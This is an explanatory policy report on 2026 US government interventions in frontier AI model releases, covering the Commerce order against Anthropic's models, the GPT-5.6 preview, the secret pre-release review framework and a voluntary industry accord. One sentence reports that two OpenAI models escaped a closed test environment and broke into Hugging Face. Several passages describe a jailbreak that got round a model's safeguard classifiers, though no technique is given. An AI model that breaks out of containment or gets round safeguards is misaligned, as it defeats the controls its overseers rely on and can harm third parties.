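# Turning case-by-case government interventions in AI model releases into a fixed process

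## What the US government did to AI model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began deciding case by case whether American companies could release their most capable AI models to the public. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold two new models from all foreign nationals, and the company switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model that was ready to launch. By 9 July the government had relented in both cases. No law specified in advance when the government would intervene, what evidence it would need or how a company could contest the result.

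These interventions were ad hoc orders or requests, each aimed at one developer or model and made without a standing procedure. The alternative is codification, which would put the conditions, steps, deadlines and limits for intervening into a regulation or statute that binds the government as well as developers. Both companies asked for something like this while they were complying. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the rules belong in "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer, and OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted a repeatable process. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce office behind the Anthropic order, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security" (S&P Global, 2026).

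### Models, weights and export licences

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available. The frontier models at issue in the summer of 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. Officials worried about the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Defenders use this ability to find and fix flaws, but attackers can use it to break into systems.

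A trained model consists of a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so publishing them cannot be undone. Some developers, including several Chinese companies, publish their weights. Anthropic and OpenAI instead sell hosted access, which means that customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on servers the developer controls or rents. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours.

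Hosting also lets a developer put safeguards between the user and the model, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of getting round the safeguards, usually by wording a request cleverly. Who can use a model can depend on these safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Organisations that get a model before or instead of the general public are called trusted partners.

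The legal terms come from trade law. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or share it with a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's office, runs these controls for civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS normally changes its requirements by publishing rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export, but lawyers dispute whether a person abroad who types a question to a model on an American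 server has received one.

### Five instruments, from a phone call to a statute

Officials can restrict a model release in different ways, which vary in who has to comply and how much work it takes to undo them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it takes to undo it | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Nobody, in law | The official drops it | The limited preview of GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
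| Agency letter | The company it names, under threat of penalties | The agency sends another letter | Commerce's letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 |
| Executive order | Federal agencies; private companies only where a statute gives the president that power | The president or a successor signs a new order | Executive Order 14409 on AI, 2 June 2026 |
| Regulation | Everyone within its scope, and the agency itself until it changes the text | The agency issues a new rule, often after public comment | The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 |
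| Statute | Everyone, including the president | Congress passes another, or a court strikes it down | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |

The instruments at the top of the table are quick and mostly private. BIS sends its letters confidentially. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. BIS sent the letter to Anthropic without interagency review.

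A regulation takes longer to make, but it can be less durable than it sounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list through the AI Diffusion Rule, and that BIS under President Trump rescinded the rule in May 2025. The executive order is different because it mostly consists of instructions from the president to his own officials. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release, and the White House reads the order as ruling out any mandatory licensing. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

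### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. By its own account, it had spent the preceding weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms, for thousands of hours in total. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the launch date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026, carried by Dawn).

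On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, called administration officials. Its researchers had written a report on a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It is still unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down...* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon would not discuss it.

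Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios's source at the company, a government caller gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but offered no details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

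Bloomberg News obtained a copy of the letter. According to its report, carried by News Times (2026), the letter barred giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for violations. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not say how. Anthropic had to infer that a jailbreak had prompted the order. A jailbreak is a different concern from the one Lutnick gave, because it affects what any user can get a model to do rather than who has access to it.

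The order restricted access only for "foreign nationals", which meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States and some Anthropic staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately, so the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. It said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Its older models remained available.

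Nolan calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been relying on Fable 5 when it became unavailable. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Four days later, a group of House members wrote to Commerce, which had not published any criteria, to ask which authorities it had relied on, how it had evaluated the models and what framework it would use in future (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

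### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, he had been Trump's AI and crypto czar and was by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Amodei refused and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks described what the jailbreak unlocked as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He wanted the restriction to end once the company had patched the flaw.

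Anthropic had published its own account the night before, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It said the bypass exposed minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying such a strict standard to everyone would stop all new frontier releases. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

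The two versions contradict each other most directly on how dangerous the bypass was. The public evidence leans towards Anthropic's version, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company later reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, which was code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. The statement of 12 June had not mentioned this code. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

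The government has published no comparable analysis. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is hard to explain the order by weak safeguards alone.

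Officials and Anthropic describe the talks differently, but their accounts could both be true of the same Friday. Officials recall hours of asking, while Anthropic recalls a 90-minute ultimatum with no reasons given. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the real problem was a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would have been averted if Anthropic had paused to look into the finding. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said nobody at the White House had raised this suspicion with it.

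The government's motive for the June order is also unclear. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In late November it was still undecided whether the full appeals court would rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Sacks denied any link between the dispute and the June order, but Hegseth greeted the export controls as proof that the Pentagon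 had been right to throw Anthropic out. None of this establishes that the order was a reprisal, but outsiders have little means of ruling it out because there are no published criteria to measure the order against.

### How the order ended

The government first eased the ban on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote in a second letter that talks had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. Fable 5 stayed under the ban. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government could see exactly who would be using it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list "at any time", according to the text quoted by Axios in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of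 Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also causes more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

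There is no public record of which of these things satisfied Commerce. Lutnick cited a new BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up with the wrong users. Fox Business said in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear what changes or assurances had led officials to relent. Another developer in the same position could not learn from the episode what it would have to do. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis of the withdrawal *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Axios noted in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that Commerce kept the power to pull access again.

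Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access to the models, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, according to a notice from its lawyers at Spencer Fane (2026), so no judge ruled on whether Commerce had the power it had used.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

After the June order, an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the government first. This rule was not in any regulation, and it was tested within two weeks.

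On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. A source familiar with the matter said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios called the request the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. It weakens the theory that the administration was targeting only Anthropic, although officials dealt with OpenAI through a conversation rather than the kind of legal order they gave Anthropic.

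OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to about 20 partners. Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI complied anyway, but wrote that this kind of government access process should not "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and foreign partners. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a wide release within weeks.

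Both allies and opponents of the administration criticized its interventions. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned in a late June post that restricting access to American models departed from Trump's own strategy "at our peril" (quoted in Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who gets access (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*).

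CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff waited in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT 5.6. The company announced that night that it would launch the model on Thursday 9 July, and Axios published the story on 8 July as *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). But a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

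That is probably legally correct, since nothing on the public record obliged OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, answers that OpenAI will have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to conceding the point at his July hearing. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies that don't follow the path set out in the June executive order now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread.

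### Choosing who gets early access

Until the summer of 2026, developers chose their own trusted partners, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration had begun to make that choice. One of them said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners. That week the White House had also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government and companies find and fix software flaws together. A person familiar with Gold Eagle said it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies can use new models.

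The White House repeated that it does not approve releases and that any testing or meetings are voluntary. CNBC's report deserves some caution because its sources were anonymous and the claim about Gold Eagle seems to come from only one of them. But the report fits what the companies had already said in public. Lutnick's second letter came with a list of permitted organisations, and OpenAI had shared the names of its preview partners with the government. On 30 June, the day the formal controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on which further Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5.

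CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September. By November, the administration had renamed CAISI to CAISSI and asked officials there to report informally to a White House office. PBS News said in *AP sources* (2026) that this arrangement raised concerns about the testers' independence.

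### The interventions compared

| Intervention | Instrument | Stated reason | Duration | Published criteria | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 | "Is informed" letter from Commerce | Possible use by foreign military intelligence; officials also cited a jailbreak | 12 to 30 June, 18 days | None | Apply for a licence or sue; Legion LegalTech's suit ended without a ruling |
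| Ban on foreign access to Mythos 5 | The same letter, eased by a second on 26 June | The same | 14 days for listed organisations, 18 for the rest | None; Commerce could change the list at any time | The same |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Request from two White House offices | "Mythos-like" capability; safeguards needed testing | 26 June to 9 July, 13 days | None | None; OpenAI could in law have refused |
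| Selection of early users | Approval of partner lists, as CNBC reported and the White House denies | Cybersecurity | From July 2026, no end date reported | None | None reported |

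## How the voluntary review framework works and why critics call it licensing

The White House has a written procedure for reviewing AI models before release but has not published it. President Trump ordered the procedure in Executive Order 14409, and officials finished it at the end of July 2026. Participation is voluntary, but critics on the left and the right call the procedure a licensing system because they doubt that a leading developer could safely decline.

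### The steps in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments 60 days to design the review. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Commerce Department, which houses BIS and CAISI, has only a consulting role.

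Officials start the review by scoring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" on a classified set of tests. The NSA director, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". That threshold is also classified, and the government will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would fall outside it unless the model also met the cyber threshold.

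A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government then jointly choose trusted partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before anyone else has the model.

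The 30 days end when the model goes to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than many press reports suggest. The order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before the general public does, so a developer that followed every step could not work out its launch date from the order. GPT-5.6 stayed at the partner stage for 13 days.

An earlier draft, leaked in May, gave the government 90 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says Trump chose not to sign that draft because it was too regulatory. The post describes the shorter window as the only major change in the final text.

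The White House relies on section 3(c) when it denies running a licensing system. It provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws, so Commerce could send its export control letter ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so if officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue under the order over the extra ten.

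### What is known about the August framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the 1 August deadline. According to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the White House presented the finished text on 4 August to a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. A month later the companies were still working largely from memory, Axios reported.

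Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one source summed up the government's message to industry as "you know what I mean". This definition is looser than the order's, which ties coverage to a score on a cyber benchmark, and it is not clear how the two fit together.

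During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the government for the document, interprets this as limiting access for the developer's own employees. If that is right, a review both delays the launch and keeps the company's engineers from freely using their newest model in the meantime. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

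Reviewing models just before release does nothing about accidents that happen earlier. In July two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights, and it expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release. This leaves a gap in containing dangerous capabilities, since nobody can recall published weights. The gap seems to reflect the limits of a voluntary scheme, because many of the best open models are Chinese and Chinese labs have little reason to cooperate with US officials. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. But the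 exemption also covers American open models, and it could give Chinese developers an advantage over American companies that go through review. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. The government agreed that month to a narrower request, but on 30 October it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It had to list them, however, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are emails and one Commerce letter telling AI companies which trusted partners the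 government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists the companies had submitted.

The records suggest that, in the joint selection of partners, a company sends officials a list of customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared. The records run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework existed. The records also support CNBC's July report that the administration was deciding who got early access.

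For the framework's legal basis, the government pointed only to a draft executive order dated 24 May, which it also withheld. It withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with a White House official's response when Axios asked in August about the decision not to publish. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

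### What a developer cannot find out

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) proposed judging the framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five basic questions about it. She wrote in early August, and reporting and court filings have since added some details, but none of the five questions has a full answer.

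| Question | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given model covered? | The framework covers closed-source models with advanced capabilities and national security risks | The benchmark, the threshold and the meaning of "state-of-the-art" |
| How long does review last? | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | When the clock starts, whether officials can extend it, and how long the partner stage lasts |
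| Who gets early access? | The government clears names from lists that companies submit | The criteria, the names, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| How can a developer contest a decision? | The executive order creates no rights that a court can enforce | Whether the framework includes any appeal within the government |
| What will the public learn? | The framework has no process for public incident reports | Whether officials will publish the number, length or results of reviews |

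The largest developers can work around some of these gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI know that their next top models will interest the government, and they can ask officials about the rest. But a company just behind them may not know whether its next model will cross the threshold, and if it was not at the August meeting, it does not know what the framework would require. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry concern that such companies will not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

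### Is it licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the framework amounts to licensing, calling it "voluntary" in name only. Groups that usually disagree with the Center for American Progress agree on this point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order creates a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used similar words to Semafor.

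Critics argue that official consent has become a condition of release, as it would be under a licensing law. A developer may lawfully release a model without any review, but in June the Commerce Department forced two models off the market with a letter, and it could do so again. Critics say a developer that knows this will not launch a model against officials' wishes.

Nobody disputes that developers can formally refuse review without penalty. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have made review mandatory through this order, because it does not invoke any statute that would allow him to.

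The critics are also right that Commerce kept its power to act. That power might not survive a lawsuit, since no judge has ruled on whether export controls cover hosted models. Even so, a developer that defied Commerce could have its product off the market for weeks or months before it won in court, and would face penalties if it lost.

The critics' argument is weakest in claiming that the June order showed what happens to a company that refuses a review. Anthropic had gone through government testing before launch. By Sacks's account, it refused a demand to fix or withdraw a model that was already on sale. The order is therefore evidence of what happens to a company that resists officials after release, and it shows that the earlier testing did not protect Anthropic. This gives companies less reason to join the framework, but it supports the critics' broader point that a model stays on the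 market only while officials are content. Kessler's July remark about the "tools" BIS can use also supports that point.

There is little evidence on how developers respond to government requests. OpenAI may have held back GPT-5.6 because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic, but a company might also accept a two-week delay to keep a good relationship with the government. No developer is publicly known to have refused a request since June, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

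The White House's denial that it approves releases is hard to accept for early access, because officials were clearing partners in writing. For general release, critics rely on one legal order and one request. Officials seem to have an informal veto over the most capable closed models, and "licensing" is a fair name for its effect on the two or three companies that build them. The word fits the rest of the industry much less well, because open models are exempt and Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

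A licensing law would also give developers protections that this arrangement lacks, such as published criteria and a decision they could appeal. The lack of such protections is closer to the center's real complaint. The center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate", but it wants Congress to attach conditions to the power, including disclosure and judicial review.

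If the White House is right that companies can decline review, the problem is instead that major developers may stay out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this would leave gaps in coverage. The companies most likely to stay out would presumably include those with the most to hide.

### Why companies might take part anyway

Developers have reasons to cooperate even without a threat. The Congressional Research Service lists closer work with defence and civilian security agencies as one benefit, although it expects participants to face more probing questions about how they built and tested their models. A source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces". That could mean they hope to be treated well or fear being treated badly, and the two motives may be hard to separate for a company that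 sells to the government.

The best evidence of real willingness is that companies were letting the government test their models long before the June order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 with the body that is now CAISI. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

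Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after release and do joint research with the developer. Companies often provide versions with some or all safeguards removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. NIST does not describe CAISI as having the power to delay or block a release.

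It is unclear how this testing relates to the new framework. Under the executive order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and neither the order nor NIST's announcement settles whether time spent on CAISI's tests counts towards the 30 days. In June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

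So critics cannot treat participation in testing as a sign of coercion. In June, a company went further than testing by delaying a launch and limiting its customers because officials asked.

### How much needs to be secret

Defenders of the framework's secrecy cite national security and note that the document is still changing. National security is a strong reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the NSA published its tests, attackers could learn which capabilities worry it most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Several critics accept this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

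Chilson's distinction seems right. An attacker would gain little from knowing when the 30-day clock starts or where a developer can appeal. De Mooy notes that export control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Agencies can also easily publish a changing document by issuing dated versions. The customer lists are harder to publish because companies have a commercial interest in keeping them private, but officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming the partners.

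In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

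Under the accord, companies agreed to supervise themselves through internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* that the standards also include protections against AI systems accessing computers they should not, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

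A White House task force under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is now setting deadlines for these promises. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors will apply are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring them.

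A developer that met both deadlines would still not know when it could release a model. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, which may well make an accident like the Hugging Face break-in less likely. But none of the reported terms gives the auditor a say in a launch or commits the government not to intervene after a successful audit, so a company could pass every audit and still receive a letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic.

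The accord has no legal penalties either, because it does not create binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that misses the December deadline would therefore risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. A developer that ignores the August framework seems to face the same risks, although the full text might show otherwise. The only penalties officials are known to have threatened over a model release are the criminal and civil ones in the June letter, which come from export control law. The White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Doing so on the current terms would legally require companies to be audited but leave decisions about releases as informal as they are now.

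## Weighing predictability and fairness against flexibility

If Congress or an agency set written rules for when officials can hold back a model, developers could plan their launches, but the rules might keep officials from responding as needed in an emergency. The tradeoff involves four qualities. Consistency means officials treat similar cases the same way. Predictability means a developer can forecast both the decision and its date. Fairness means officials give a company notice and reasons, hear its response and show no favouritism. Flexibility means officials can act on dangers the rule-writers didn't foresee.

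A process can have some of these qualities and lack others. A regulation that made every model from one named company wait 90 days while its rivals launched freely would be predictable but unfair. An agency that ran the same tests on every model but took anywhere from two months to a year to finish them would be consistent but slow, and companies couldn't plan launches around it.

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did well only on flexibility. Officials issued a binding letter about a day after Amazon's first call, but Anthropic says they gave it little notice and no technical details. The order also looks inconsistent if Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could find the same software flaws.

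### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when judging someone's conduct.

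The timing determines who has to work out what the law requires. Rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers have to study the problem in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, because each person has to guess what an official will later decide, and each official has to work out the answer afresh. Lawmakers do the work for a rule once, so a rule is worth the effort for conduct that happens often and in much the same way. If the conduct is rare or varied, they waste much of that effort on cases that never arise. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law intends when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires.

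Rules also give the wrong result in some cases. A speed limit can penalize a careful driver on an empty road and allow a reckless one in fog. Lawmakers can reduce such errors by writing a more detailed rule, but a detailed rule takes more work to write and to follow. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate choice from when its content is decided.

Model releases are frequent, which favours fixed rules. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each had a top model before the government in the same month. The case for flexibility is that releases vary in their safeguards and in who can use the models, and that models improve so fast that a technical limit written in spring may be out of date by autumn.

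The best amount of flexibility therefore probably differs between parts of the decision. Every release raises the same questions of who decides, when the review period starts and what evidence the company can see, and the answers remain valid as models improve. Deciding how much hacking ability is too much is harder, and the answer depends partly on how well defenders have patched their software. Kaplow's reasoning supports a fixed procedure much more strongly than a fixed technical threshold.

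The June order did not even apply a standard in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic had no published test to consult before it launched. A driver accused of unreasonable speed knew beforehand that the speed had to be reasonable. A vague published standard, such as "serious risk to national security", would still have given the company something to argue about.

### Why uncertainty delays investment

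Uncertainty about a future decision can hold back a company even when it expects a good outcome on average. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1983) explains that a firm that cannot undo an investment has to weigh the extra returns from committing early against what it would learn by waiting. In a 1980 working paper version, he wrote that the firm should invest only when delay costs more than the information is worth.

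*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) explains the idea by analogy with financial options. A firm that can still choose whether to invest holds something like an option, which it gives up when it commits.

A hypothetical project costs $100 million, which the firm cannot get back. It will be worth $160 million if regulators leave it alone and $60 million if they restrict it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A firm that invests today expects to make $10 million. A firm that waits for the regulators' decision invests only if they leave the project alone, so it has a 50% chance of making $60 million, an expected profit of $30 million. It will therefore wait unless the delay costs more than $20 million. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a 1990 paper by Pindyck, concludes that a government that wants more investment may achieve more through stability and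 credibility than through tax incentives or interest rates.

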